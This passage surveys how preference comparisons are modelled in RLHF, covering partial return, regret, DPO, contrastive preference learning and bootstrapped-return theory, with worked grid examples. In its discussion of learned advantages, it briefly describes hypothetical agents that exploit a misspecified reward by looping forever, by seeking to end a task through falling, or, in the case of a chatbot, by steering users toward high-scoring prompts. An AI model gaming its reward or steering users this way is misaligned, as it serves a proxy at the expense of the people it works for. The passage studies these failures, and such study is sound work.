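People had to keep comparing clips throughout training. When the researchers collected comparisons only at the start, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it kept up endless volleys. Early clips show clumsy play, so a reward function fitted to them can assign badly wrong rewards to the behaviour of a better policy.

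These results are weaker evidence about how people judge clips, because the instructions told raters to "only decide on events you actually witness in the clip" and to ignore how the agent had got there, in effect asking them to judge by partial return. Even so, some raters seem to have looked ahead. In Enduro they tended to reward any progress towards passing a car, and the resulting agent beat one trained on the true score with the same kind of algorithm. The method therefore succeeded in Enduro partly because raters departed from the partial-return model.

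Other instructions don't fit any reward function. For a hopping robot, raters were told to prefer the clip with more movement to the right, and to use height as a tiebreaker if the two were "roughly tied". Suppose the robot moves slightly further in clip A than in B, and slightly further in B than in C, but is highest in C and lowest in A. A rater who treats these slight differences as ties prefers B to A and C to B. But if the difference in distance between A and C is too large to count as a tie, the rater prefers A to C. These preferences form a cycle, so no partial returns can reproduce them. The robot still learned to hop, so the model can be a useful approximation even when it is not literally true.

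### Other feedback as choices

People also give feedback by demonstrating a task, pushing a robot's arm or switching a machine off. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat all of these as choices governed by the same rule. An algorithm needs to know which options the person had and which trajectory (a full sequence of states and actions) each option stands for. If option c stands for trajectory ψ(c), the chance of choosing it is

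P(c) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′)))

where the sum runs over all options c′, r is the total reward of a trajectory, and β measures how reliably the person picks the best option. If an option could lead to several trajectories, the formula uses their average reward.

| Feedback | Assumed options | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two trajectories shown | The trajectory itself |
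| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have performed | The trajectory itself |
| Correction | Every push the person could have given | The robot's path, bent smoothly to follow that push |
| Switching off | Switch off or do nothing | Staying put or carrying on |
| Reward or punishment | Reward or punish | What the robot did or what the person expected it to do |

Suppose a robot with muddy wheels is heading for Ana's rug. If carrying on has a total reward of −3 and staying put has −1, then with β = 1 she switches the robot off 88% of the time. If she presses the switch, that is therefore evidence against carrying on, while leaving it alone would be evidence in favour. The last row of the table reflects experiments in which people rewarded and punished robots relative to their expectations, so a punished behaviour was not necessarily bad in absolute terms.

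An algorithm can combine several kinds of feedback by multiplying their probabilities, as long as the answers are independent given the reward function. It can also learn from which kind of feedback a person chooses. If Ana switches the robot off when she could have nudged it, she probably thought a nudge would not be enough.

The main danger is assuming the wrong set of options. If Ana always walks to work along the street because the park gate is locked, an algorithm that counts the park among her options will infer that she dislikes it. Comparisons avoid this problem because the experimenter chooses both options and shows them to her.

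Researchers still use this framework. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared how far different kinds of feedback narrow down the possible reward functions in a small simulated task. Demonstrations narrowed them most when each kind of feedback was limited to five queries, but comparisons did so when queries were unlimited. One demonstration is evidence against every reward function that would have made some other behaviour better, whereas one comparison concerns a single pair of trajectories. But comparisons can also rank poor trajectories that nobody would demonstrate. Jeon and colleagues likewise found that demonstrations were the best feedback to request early on and comparisons the best for later refinement.

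### Language models as the one-step case

A chatbot produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, but in standard RLHF developers treat the whole response, rather than each token, as one action. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the resulting task as one in which the state is a prompt from a dataset, the response does not determine the next prompt, and there is usually no discounting. The reward model gives each pair of prompt x and response y a single score, r(x, y), and the logit rule applies to the difference between two scores.

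Scoring the response as a whole avoids some of the difficulties of sequential tasks. The task ends with the response, so there is no later reward for a rater to ignore. The score also need not be a sum over tokens, so it can represent a preference for variety within a text. But both advantages depend on treating the response as the end of the task. In a conversation, a clarifying question may be a poor answer in itself but lead to a much better one. A rater who compares it with a confident guess has to decide whether to count that later benefit.

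Treating responses as single actions also allows developers to skip the separate reward model, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Their method, known as DPO, starts from the usual objective of RLHF, which is to earn a high reward without moving too far from a reference model, normally the chatbot before this stage of training. If π(y|x) is the probability that the trained chatbot gives response y to prompt x, and π_ref(y|x) is the reference model's probability, training maximises the average of

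r(x, y) − β · log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

over the chatbot's own responses. Here β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model, unlike the β of Jeon and colleagues. The best policy is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, divide the objective by β and substitute this formula. The objective becomes log Z(x) minus the average of log[π(y|x) / π*(y|x)]. The first term does not depend on the policy. The average in the second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies, which is never negative and equals zero only when they are the same.

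Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B. The reference model produces each half the time, and raters pick A 73% of the time, which implies a reward gap of 1. With β = 1, the best policy also produces A 73% of the time. With β = 0.1, it produces A more than 99.99% of the time. The developer's choice of β therefore determines how strongly the chatbot favors the response that most raters prefer.

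The next step is to solve the formula for the reward:

r(x, y) = β · log[π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β · log Z(x)

Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, because it is a sum over every possible response. But the logit rule uses only the difference between two rewards, and both responses answer the same prompt, so the Z(x) terms cancel:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(h(A) − h(B)))), where h(y) = β · log[π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

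Developers replace π* with the chatbot they are training and minimise the cross-entropy loss. The chatbot serves as its own reward model, so each comparison adjusts its probabilities directly and this stage needs no reinforcement learning.

The terms cancel only if the two options have the same starting point. The clips of Christiano and colleagues generally began in different states, so the terms would not have cancelled. The one-step assumption also makes one ambiguity in the reward harmless. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding any function of the prompt to the reward changes neither the predicted choices nor the best policy. In a task with many steps, however, a bonus that depends on the state can change the best policy, because the agent's actions influence which states it reaches.

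In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat reinforcement learning on summarisation and single-turn dialogue. Developers later used it for models such as Llama 3 Instruct and Tülu 3. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reinforcement learning still comes out ahead, although it costs more and is more complex. The DPO derivation does not establish what raters respond to, and under a rival account, the scores in language-model training measure the quality of decisions, not reward.

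### Comparing whole runs of an agent

Chatbots now hold long conversations and work as agents that search, run code and use other tools over many turns. For conversations, developers normally collect a preference only on the final response and treat the earlier turns as part of the prompt, so each comparison still covers a single step.

Some researchers compare entire agent runs. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) applies the Bradley–Terry model to pairs of runs and trains on them with a version of DPO. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) provides a benchmark of paired runs with tool use, which is also meant for training reward models and choosing the best of several attempts. Published recipes for large open models use such comparisons less and rely more on rewards that a computer can check, such as whether an answer is correct. The last stage of DeepSeek's R1 recipe added reward models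 based on preferences. The leading closed developers do not publish their full methods.

Partial returns are of little use for comparing short segments of a run that is rewarded only at the end. *Drowning in Routine* (2026) models an agent's task this way. Any segment that stops before the end has a partial return of zero, so the partial-return model predicts that people are equally likely to prefer a segment in which the agent finds the bug and one in which it deletes the wrong file. Comparing complete runs fixes this but gives coarse feedback. If a thirty-turn run fails because of a mistake on turn 12, the comparison does not show which turn was at fault, and training methods that give each run one score apply that score to all thirty turns.

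DPO is also harder to justify for whole runs. Its derivation assumes that the policy can make any good outcome more likely, but an agent that runs a search cannot choose what the search returns. If tool results are random, the formula for the best policy would require changing their probabilities too, so the derivation is no longer exact.

### The case for partial return and its assumptions

The strongest practical argument for the partial return model is that fitting it does not require solving the task. To score a segment, the algorithm only adds up the predicted rewards inside it. If the model used action values instead, every change to the penalty for the puddle could alter the best route from every cell, and the algorithm would have to recompute those routes. Learning from demonstrations is similarly demanding, because the denominator of the logit rule includes everything the person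 could have done, rather than just the two segments in a comparison.

Raters can also make comparisons without being able to do the task themselves, and Kaufmann and colleagues add that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine. The model has stayed in use because it has worked in practice. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, report that most preference-based reinforcement learning methods still follow the 2017 framework closely.

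The model assumes that people ignore what happens after a segment ends. Suppose that one clip of Pong ends with the ball about to pass the agent's paddle, and another with the ball about to pass the opponent's. Neither clip includes a point, so if the true reward is the score, the model predicts that raters will choose each clip equally often. Most raters would surely prefer the second. The learned reward function can fit their answers by rewarding the ball's position, but it then mixes the goal with the raters' predictions of how play will continue. Even when raters do ignore the future, there are proofs that preferences based on partial returns can fail to reveal the reward function.

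A second assumption is that noise is the same for every pair, so two pairs with the same reward gap should produce equally many errors, however confusing the clips are. If one way of driving is better than another by 1 unit of reward per second, the model predicts that raters choose it 73% of the time in one-second clips, 95% in three-second clips and almost always in ten-second clips. This pattern is odd because a long agent run can be harder to judge than a short one. Longer clips do provide context, though, and Christiano and colleagues found them more informative per clip but less informative per frame.

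Muslimani and colleagues respond to uneven noise by changing the loss. Under cross-entropy, an answer that contradicts a predicted reward gap of 10 adds about 10 to the loss, and one that contradicts a gap of 20 adds about 20. Their alternative, Soft-TAC, caps the penalty at 2. They prove that in an idealised limit, errors do not change the best-fitting reward function as long as each answer is more likely to be right than wrong. In tests on three simulated tasks, Soft-TAC matched or beat cross-entropy, and in the racing game Gran Turismo 7 it produced more distinct driving styles. However, in the same limit, every reward function that orders all the pairs correctly fits equally well, so choice frequencies no longer show how large the reward gaps are.

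The third assumption is that all the answers come from one reward function. Christiano and colleagues list inconsistency between contractors as one possible reason why human answers were often somewhat less useful than simulated ones on the Atari games. Averaging can also hide strong preferences. If half the raters always choose fast driving and half always choose gentle driving, the best-fitting reward gap is zero, so the algorithm treats the two styles as equally good even though every rater prefers one of them.

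## The view that people compare the quality of decisions

A rater who prefers the Pong clip in which the ball is about to pass the opponent's paddle cannot be adding up points, because neither clip contains any. Knox and colleagues propose that people judge how good the actions were. Their measure is regret, the expected reward that a segment's actions lose compared with the best actions. They keep the logit rule but apply it to regret, so that the segment with less regret is the likelier choice:

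P(segment 1 over segment 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(regret₂ − regret₁)))

### Regret without chance events

If every action has a certain result, the regret of a segment is

regret = V(start) − [partial return + V(end)]

where V is the state value under the best policy. V(start) is the most that anyone could have earned from the first state. The bracket contains what the segment earned plus the most that anyone could still earn afterwards. A segment made up of best actions has a regret of 0, and every other segment has a positive regret.

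Take the two segments that start in row 3, column 2 of Ana's grid, four steps from the goal:

| | Right, then right | Left, then down |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the first cell | −4 | −4 |
| Partial return | −2 | −2 |
| Value of the last cell | −2 | −6 |
| Regret | 0 | 4 |

The partial-return model predicts an even split, while the regret model predicts that 98% of raters choose the first segment. The starting distance makes no difference. In a larger grid, starting five steps from the goal, two steps towards it and two steps away from it also have regrets of 0 and 4. Under the regret model, answers about such a pair give information about the penalty for a step. If the penalty is c per step, the gap in regret is 4c, so a 98% share implies that c is about 1.

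Knox and colleagues also describe two clips of a car. In the first, the car speeds towards a brick wall, and the clip ends just before the impact. In the second, a car about to hit the wall swerves and escapes with a scrape. Suppose that a crash has a reward of −100 and a scrape has a reward of −1. The first clip ends before the crash, so its partial return is 0 against −1 for the second, and the partial-return model predicts that 73% of raters prefer the first. But the first clip has a regret of 100, because the car started in safety and can no longer avoid the wall. The second has a regret of 0, because a scrape was the best result still available. The regret model therefore predicts that practically everyone prefers the second.

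Regret also provides a way to compare short clips from tasks that give a reward only at the end. When a coding agent deletes the wrong file, its regret rises at once, even if the penalty comes thirty turns later. In *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025) plotted 5,000 samples from a simulated robot that picks objects out of a bin. Most of the reward came when the task was completed, but regret was spread much more evenly over the task.

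In this model, a good starting position does not make a clip more likely to be preferred. If one traveller starts two steps from the goal and reaches it in two steps, and another starts six steps away and takes two optimal steps, both have a regret of 0, so the model predicts that raters will choose each clip equally often. Some raters may still prefer the clip that ends at the goal, and the model can explain their preference only as noise.

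The two models make the same predictions if chance plays no part and both segments start in the same state and run to the end of the task, because V(start) then cancels and V(end) is zero for both. Their predictions can differ when segments stop before the task ends, start in different states, or are affected by chance.

### The lottery ticket that wins

Suppose a lottery ticket costs 1 and has a 1-in-1,000 chance of a prize of 500, so buying it loses 0.5 on average. The best action is to keep the money, so V(start) is 0. If the ticket wins, the partial return is 499, and the formula above gives a regret of −499, as if buying the ticket had been far better than the best decision.

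Knox and colleagues correct this by measuring the luck in each step, which is how much better the step turned out than its action value Q had promised:

luck = [reward + V(next state)] − Q(state, action)

They add this amount to the regret of the step. The winning ticket had luck of 499 − (−0.5) = 499.5, so its regret becomes −499 + 499.5 = 0.5. A losing ticket has an uncorrected regret of 1 and luck of −0.5, which also makes 0.5. In general, the reward and the value of the next state cancel, which leaves

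regret = sum over steps of [V(state) − Q(state, action)]

This is the negative of the summed advantages. A discount factor applies to regrets just as it does to rewards.

People may not make this correction. Knox and colleagues suspect that raters can judge either decisions or outcomes, and that training or the wording of the question can influence which they judge. The uncorrected formula suits raters who judge outcomes. If raters simply enjoy seeing a lottery ticket win, an algorithm that uses the corrected formula will wrongly infer that they approve of buying tickets.

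### Recomputing the best policy

Regret takes more computation than partial return because it depends on the best policy. Suppose the puddle is in row 1, column 2 of the grid, and Ana starts in the top left corner. The route straight through the puddle takes three steps, and the shortest dry route takes five. If the algorithm currently estimates the extra penalty for the puddle at 1, the wet route has a total penalty of 4 and the dry route 5, so stepping down to avoid the puddle has a regret of 1. If the estimate rises to 3, the wet route's total penalty becomes 6, and stepping into the puddle has a regret of 1 instead. After each such change, the algorithm has to find the best routes again before it can score the next comparison. Early methods of inverse reinforcement learning, which infer rewards from behaviour, had the same difficulty.

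Knox and colleagues reduce the work with successor features. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as steps taken and puddles entered. For a fixed policy, the successor features of a state are the expected totals of each feature from there onward. From the top left-hand corner, the wet route has totals of three steps and one puddle, and the dry route has five steps and no puddles. These totals do not depend on the weights, so the algorithm computes them once. Given any new estimate of the weights, it multiplies and adds to get the value of each route, then takes the better one. (In practice it uses a weighted average that favours the better one, because the fitting procedure needs a smooth function.)

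The approximation depends on the stored policies. If none of them is close to the best policy for the true reward, the algorithm underestimates how well the agent could have done. Knox and colleagues built their collection by generating random reward functions and finding a good policy for each, which is feasible in a small grid with six features. Even there, learning was slower than with partial return, and the loss was unstable during training.

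The two models were compared on 100 randomly generated grid tasks, with each model learning from simulated raters who followed it. The regret model led to near-optimal behaviour in more tasks at every dataset size, with and without noise in the answers. Regret-based answers would therefore be more useful to a learner if people gave them, whether or not they actually do.

### Learning the policy directly

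Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, avoid the recomputation altogether by learning a policy and no reward function. Their method, known as CPL, relies on a version of reinforcement learning that gives the agent a bonus for acting unpredictably. At each step, a policy π earns

r(s, a) − α · log π(a|s)

where s is the state, a is the action and α sets the size of the bonus. In each state, the best policy therefore maximises the average of Q(s, a) − α · log π(a|s). The algebra is the same as in the derivation of DPO, and the solution is

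π*(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a)/α) / Z(s)

where Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The value of the state, with the bonus included, is α · log Z(s). Subtracting it from Q(s, a) gives the advantage:

A(s, a) = α · log π*(a|s)

Since regret is the negative of the summed advantages, the logarithms of the policy's own probabilities can take the place of regret. The score of a segment becomes

S = α · Σ γᵗ · log π(aₜ|sₜ)

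where γ is the discount factor, and the loss for a comparison is

loss = −log [exp(S⁺) / (exp(S⁺) + exp(S⁻))]

where S⁺ is the score of the chosen segment and S⁻ that of the rejected one. Nothing in this formula requires the algorithm to search for a best policy or predict what happens next.

Suppose the policy starts by choosing each of the four moves in Ana's grid a quarter of the time. Both segments in the table above then have the same score, so the predicted split is even. Now suppose training raises each good move to 45% and lowers each bad one to 5%. With α = 1 and γ = 1, the scores are 2 · log 0.45 = −1.6 and 2 · log 0.05 = −6.0, and the predicted share for the first segment is 99%.

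The bonus slightly changes the meaning of regret. If two moves are equally good and the others are hopeless, the best policy chooses each good move half the time, so each has an advantage of −0.69 instead of 0. Segments that pass through states with many good options therefore score a little worse than segments with only one good option at each step. A smaller α weakens this effect.

Hejna and colleagues prove that CPL finds the best policy if it has unlimited comparisons from raters who follow this version of the regret model. With limited data, many policies fit equally well. One of their examples has three actions, and raters are evenly split between the first two. A policy that gives these two actions 50% each has the same loss as one that gives them 10% each and puts 80% on the third action, which nobody has judged. To discourage policies like the second, Hejna and colleagues multiply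 the score of the rejected segment by a number λ between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.5, the loss is 0.88 for the first policy and 1.43 for the second.

DPO is the special case of CPL in which the task ends after one step and both options start in the same state, so the state value cancels and only the difference in reward remains. Hejna and colleagues also give a version of CPL that includes a reference policy and extends DPO to segments of many steps. Unlike DPO, CPL allows the two segments to start in different states, because an advantage measures each action against what was possible in its own state.

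### How well contrastive preference learning works

Hejna and colleagues tested CPL on six tasks with a simulated robot arm, such as opening a drawer. They recorded 2,500 attempts per task by policies that succeeded about half the time, cut them into segments of 64 steps, and used a simulated rater to label pairs of segments by regret. The main baseline, P-IQL, learns a reward function under the partial-return model and then trains a policy on it. A simpler baseline, supervised fine-tuning, imitates the preferred segments.

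When the algorithms received the positions of the arm and objects as numbers, and each segment appeared in only one comparison, CPL had the highest success rate in five of the six tasks. When they received images, CPL and P-IQL performed about equally well if each segment appeared in only one comparison, and CPL won four tasks and tied one if the rater had compared every pair of segments. On images, CPL trained in 10.2 hours and used 2.1 million parameters, compared with 16.5 hours and 9.6 million parameters for P-IQL.

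The simulated rater followed the model that CPL assumes, though Hejna and colleagues argue that such labels should help P-IQL too. They also tested both methods with 100 or 500 real human comparisons on each of four datasets of walking and hopping robots. CPL scored higher than P-IQL on three datasets and much lower on the fourth, 48 against 72. Hejna and colleagues suggest that the answers in the fourth dataset may not follow regret, because one person gave them using rules planned in advance.

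Cho and colleagues reran the robot-arm comparison with labels they describe as possibly noisier, using four kinds of dataset for each of the six tasks. CPL's average success rate was lower than P-IQL's in 23 of the 24 combinations and lower than supervised fine-tuning's in 21. Some of the gaps were small, but the pattern suggests that CPL's lead in the original tests depended on accurate estimates of regret, which human raters are unlikely to supply.

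CPL also requires knowledge of how the rater discounts the future, which Hejna and colleagues acknowledge would be hard to find out. Other researchers have still built on it. For example, *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* adapts the CPL loss to learn safe policies from recorded behaviour.

### Mistaking advantage for reward

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation for why methods based on partial return work as well as they do if people judge by regret. The partial-return and regret models both apply the logit rule to a sum of numbers, one for each step. In the partial-return model, these numbers are treated as rewards, but if the raters follow regret, the numbers that best fit their answers are advantages. The algorithm therefore learns an advantage function and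 then uses it as a reward function to train a policy.

In Ana's grid, the true reward is −1 for every step. An algorithm that learns from regret-based answers assigns 0 to a step towards the goal and −2 to a step away from it. These numbers differ from the true rewards, but an agent that maximises their sum still takes the shortest route.

Knox and colleagues prove that this holds whenever the highest number in every state is exactly 0. The best possible total from any state is then 0, and an agent can achieve it only by taking an action marked 0 at every step. Those actions are also the best ones under the true reward. The mistake can speed up learning, because the agent learns at each step whether its action was good, without waiting for the consequences. In simulations, a standard learning algorithm needed less experience with the learned advantages than with the true rewards. The discount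 factor also stops mattering. But most of this training is unnecessary, since an agent could choose the action with the highest number in each state.

Problems arise when the highest number is not 0. If both segments in a comparison have the same length, adding a constant to every step leaves the predicted choices unchanged, so the data do not determine that constant. Suppose the algorithm adds 1.5. A step towards the goal now gives a reward of 1.5 and a step away gives −0.5, so an agent that walks back and forth between two cells gains 1 on every round trip. It will never go to the goal, because reaching it ends the task and stops the reward. If the constant is negative instead, every loop loses reward and the agent tries to end the task as soon as it can. A robot that is meant to keep patrolling, and can end its task only by falling down the stairs, would then try to fall.

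Knox and colleagues tested this account in 1,080 training runs on small grid tasks. Treating the learned advantages as rewards changed performance in only 75 runs, and in 73 of those it changed in the direction they had predicted from the most rewarding loop.

One remedy is to include segments that continue after the task has ended, with a fixed value of 0 for each extra step. This gives the other numbers a known reference point, and in the simulations it moved the highest number in each state closer to 0, but not all the way. Another remedy is to subtract the highest number in each state from all the numbers in that state. That works if people's preferences follow regret, but it can change which policy is best if they follow partial return, so Knox and colleagues advise against it.

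An advantage function is also specific to the environment in which the algorithm learned it. If someone builds a wall across the grid, the true reward of −1 per step still leads an agent to the shortest route around it. The old advantages may keep directing the agent into the wall, because they reflect which way was best before the wall was there.

### What a chatbot's reward model measures

Standard RLHF treats each response as a complete task. In a conversation, this amounts to setting the discount factor between turns to 0, since the chatbot receives no credit for how its response affects later turns. Knox and colleagues find this choice hard to justify if the scores are rewards.

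If raters' choices follow the regret model, the same score measures an advantage, which includes the response's effect on the rest of the conversation. A clarifying question can then have the highest score because it leads to a better answer two turns later. Picking the response with the highest score is the right policy whatever the discount factor. The training code is the same under either interpretation of the score.

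The success of chatbots is not evidence for this appealing interpretation, because both interpretations lead to the same training. It is correct only if raters think about the later turns. If they judge each response as a finished product, the scores don't reflect those turns under either interpretation.

The interpretation matters if developers want to add up scores over a conversation. Comparisons leave a constant undetermined for each prompt. This is harmless in a single response, but a chatbot that maximises the total score could gain by steering the user towards prompts with high constants, much as the agent in the grid gains by walking in circles. Choosing the best response at each turn avoids this problem. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) presents a method similar to DPO whose training objective uses negative regret instead of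 reward. The method allows for the policy that produced a response not being the best one.

### Whether judges can recognise a good decision

The regret model assumes that people can tell the best actions from worse ones when they see them. Knox and colleagues expect this assumption to fail where raters lack expertise, and compare it with the common assumption that people who demonstrate a task perform it nearly optimally. In chess, for example, a beginner can easily see that White has lost a queen but may not see that the loss was a winning sacrifice. If 88% of beginners prefer a quiet move to the sacrifice, the model infers that the sacrifice has 2 more units of regret, when in fact it has less. The noise in the logit rule allows for occasional slips but not for a mistake that most raters share, and collecting more answers from them does not correct it.

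The assumption is less demanding when both segments start in the same state and chance plays no part. V(start) then cancels, so the rater only has to compare the reward each segment earned and how good its final state is, without knowing the best first move. If the segments start in different states, the rater must also know the best result possible from each start. A developer using the regret model can therefore make the rater's job easier by choosing pairs with a common start.

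Knox and colleagues also tested the regret model under unfavourable conditions, using a delivery task they designed so that people could easily spot bad driving but would struggle to find the best route from most places. Regret still predicted participants' choices better than partial return did, so the model can be an improvement even when raters' judgement is imperfect.

Another objection is that an advantage values each action as if the best policy were followed from then on, which a rater may not assume. Joining a fast motorway may be the best move for an expert driver but a terrible one for a learner, so a rater watching the learner may rate it poorly. Cho and colleagues therefore define regret as V(state) minus the action value under the policy that produced the segment. In their robot-arm tests, an algorithm based on this definition had a higher average success rate than CPL in 22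 of the 24 combinations. However, the algorithm requires information about which policy produced each segment, and recorded datasets often lack it.

Cho and colleagues still compare the segment with the best policy. *SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) drops that comparison, because a judge who does not know the best policy cannot estimate regret meaningfully. In its model, the judge adds up the rewards in the segment and then forecasts how the policy on the screen will do from the last action onward. The forecast may be wrong by up to a fixed amount. Longer segments reduce the effect of forecast errors, because discounting shrinks whatever comes after the segment, but they also leave fewer comparisons for the same viewing time. In simulations with a running robot, the best segment length accordingly grew with the amount of footage the judge could watch.

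Raters may lack the skill to forecast what a policy will do from a few seconds of its behaviour, though this may be easier than working out the best policy. The simulations do not test whether raters have this skill, because Assmus and colleagues gave their simulated judges the actual rewards from the rest of each run, which no human rater would have seen.

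## The view that people add what they expect to happen next

Neither partial return nor regret explains why many people would prefer a two-step clip from Ana's grid that ends at the goal to an equally efficient one that ends four steps away. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose a model that predicts this preference. A person scores a segment by its bootstrapped return, which is the partial return plus the value V that the person assigns to the last state:

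score = r(s₀, a₀) + r(s₁, a₁) + … + r(s_{T−1}, a_{T−1}) + V(s_T)

The logit rule then applies to the difference between the two clips' scores. The scores are −2 + 0 = −2 and −2 − 4 = −6, so the model predicts that 98% of people prefer the first clip.

V reflects what the person expects to happen next, which may be wrong. In the regret model, V is instead the true value of a state under the best policy. If the person's expectations match that policy and the task is deterministic, the two models make the same prediction for any two segments that start in the same state. There is some evidence that people look ahead. In the experiments in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), people's choices stayed correlated with the change in state value over a segment, whichever question the researchers asked.

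### The treasure grid

Marklund and Van Roy illustrate the role of beliefs with a robot that should reach a treasure quickly. To put numbers on their example, suppose the robot starts in cell 2 of a single row of seven cells and the treasure is in cell 7. Each step has a reward of −1. Path A goes one step left and path B goes two steps right. Ben knows there is a wall at the left end. Ana wrongly believes the row wraps around, so that a robot moving left from cell 1 reappears in cell 7.

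| | Path A (ends in cell 1) | Path B (ends in cell 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −1 | −2 |
| Ben's value for the last cell | −6 | −3 |
| Ben's bootstrapped return | −7 | −5 |
| Ana's value for the last cell | −1 | −3 |
| Ana's bootstrapped return | −2 | −5 |

Ana and Ben want the same thing, but Ana picks path A 95% of the time and Ben picks path B 88% of the time. The partial-return model predicts that each picks path A 73% of the time, whatever they believe.

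Suppose that an algorithm's map of the grid includes the wall, and that the algorithm uses the regret model and assumes Ana knows about the wall too. Her choices then imply that moving left is a good decision. In a row with a wall, that can only be true if there is something valuable on the left, so the algorithm infers a large reward there, even though Ana's choices came from a false belief about the grid. A robot trained on this reward would repeatedly drive into the left-hand wall.

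The bootstrapped model can attribute Ana's mistake to V instead. The algorithm fits her choices with a reward of −1 per step and a high value for cell 1. It then discards V, plans with the reward and its own map, and sends the robot right. Similarly, a chess player may prefer clips in which the opponent loses a queen. The algorithm should attribute this preference to V and assign reward only to winning.

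### The alignment theorem

Marklund and Van Roy prove that this separation is possible under two axioms. The first concerns lotteries over endless histories. Write ℓ ≽ ℓ′ if the person finds lottery ℓ at least as good as ℓ′, and let v(ℓ) be the expected discounted sum of rewards. The axiom requires a reward function r such that

ℓ ≽ ℓ′ if and only if the limit of v(ℓ) − v(ℓ′), as the discount factor approaches 1, is at least 0.

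The person prefers the option with the higher average reward per step or, if the averages are equal, the one expected to lead in total reward. This assumes outright that summed rewards can represent the person's goal, which can fail when the person likes variety. Van Roy (2025) adds in *Reward Learning* that people may attach rewards to things that the algorithm's description of the state leaves out. The algorithm would then have to work out the states as well as the rewards.

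The second axiom connects segments to lotteries. Write h ≽∂ h′ if the person finds segment h at least as good as h′. There must be a policy π and transition probabilities P, which describe the future as the person imagines it, such that

h ≽∂ h′ if and only if (h, then the future under π and P) ≽ (h′, then the future under π and P).

Under these axioms, some pair (r, V) reproduces all of the person's preferences between segments. In any such pair, r also represents the person's preferences between lotteries over endless histories. The imagined π and P do not have to be correct.

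The proof has to deal with the fact that rewards summed over an endless future may be infinite. Let r̄ be the average reward per step in the future that the person imagines. Subtracting r̄ from every reward leaves a finite total, so the worth of a segment and its imagined future is

sum over the segment of [r(s, a) − r̄] + V(s_T)

where V(s_T) is the expected sum of r − r̄ from the last state onward. This is a bootstrapped return. The person's beliefs affect V and r̄, but r̄ is the same number at every step. The inferred reward r − r̄ therefore differs from the true reward only by a constant, which changes the average reward of every endless future equally and leaves their order alone.

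The preferences determine the reward function up to a positive factor and a constant. When two segments end in the same state, V cancels from the comparison. If a step is worth 0.6 on a scale from the worst step (0) to the best (1), a long segment that repeats it should be about as good as one made up of 60% best steps and 40% worst steps. Any reward function that fits the preferences must therefore put the step at 0.6 on that scale. Von Neumann and Morgenstern measured utility in the same way, but with probabilities instead of frequencies over time. The argument uses segments that jump freely between states, which a real environment may never produce.

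As with learned advantages, the constant can mislead an agent if the task can end. An algorithm can avoid this by treating the end of the task as a state that lasts forever and receives the same constant.

### Effects that must fade

The theorem also requires that, in the future the person imagines, the long-run share of time spent in each state does not depend on where the segment ended. Under this condition, Ana can believe that a wrong turn delays the robot by ten steps, but not that it strands the robot for good. Suppose she thinks that a fall would trap the robot in a pit with a reward of 0 forever, while a robot at the goal receives 1 per step forever. The difference in total reward grows without limit, so no finite V can represent it, and r̄ is no longer a single number. This is a serious restriction, because irreversible accidents are among the outcomes people most want a machine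 to avoid. Games are easier to handle, since an analyst can assume that a new one begins whenever one ends.

The second axiom also excludes some people whose goals the algorithm could recover. Suppose that acting in state 1 earns a reward of 1, acting in state 2 earns a reward of −1, and a person judges segments only by partial return. She prefers a segment that moves from state 1 to state 2 over one that contains only state 1, because the first has already earned 1. No imagined future is consistent with this preference, since the first segment is the second followed by the worst possible transition. Marklund and Van Roy solve the problem by adding a fictitious state with no reward and supposing that she imagines every segment leading there.

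### Estimating rewards and expectations together

To fit the model, an algorithm gives every combination of state and action a reward and every state a value. It computes the bootstrapped returns of the two segments in each comparison and adjusts the rewards and values together to minimise the cross-entropy loss. Ana's four-by-four grid would need 64 rewards and 16 values. In larger tasks, neural networks can represent the reward and value functions. Unlike fitting the regret model, this does not require finding the best policy, because the algorithm estimates V from people's choices instead of computing it from the rewards.

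The data can separate the two functions because a choice between segments that end in the same state depends only on rewards, while a choice between segments with equal rewards and different endings depends only on V. Separating goals from beliefs is harder when the data contain only a person's own actions. Rawat and Rust explain that an analyst cannot in general recover rewards, beliefs and the discount factor together from such data. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) describes a similar difficulty with choices under uncertainty, which give little information about how expected utility divides into beliefs and utilities. Comparisons of segments make the separation easier because they show outcomes. The person must therefore be able to see, at least to some extent, whether the segment serves her goals.

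Marklund and Van Roy tested the procedure in a simulation, without human subjects. Two simulated people wanted a robot to reach the top right-hand corner of a five-by-five grid and stay there. The reward was 1 in that corner and 0 elsewhere. Both people expected the robot to have a 90% chance of making progress at each step and otherwise to stay put, but the second also believed that it could pass through the outer walls and reappear on the opposite side. The bottom left-hand corner is therefore eight steps from the goal for the first person, with a value of −8.9, and two steps for the second, with a value of −2.2.

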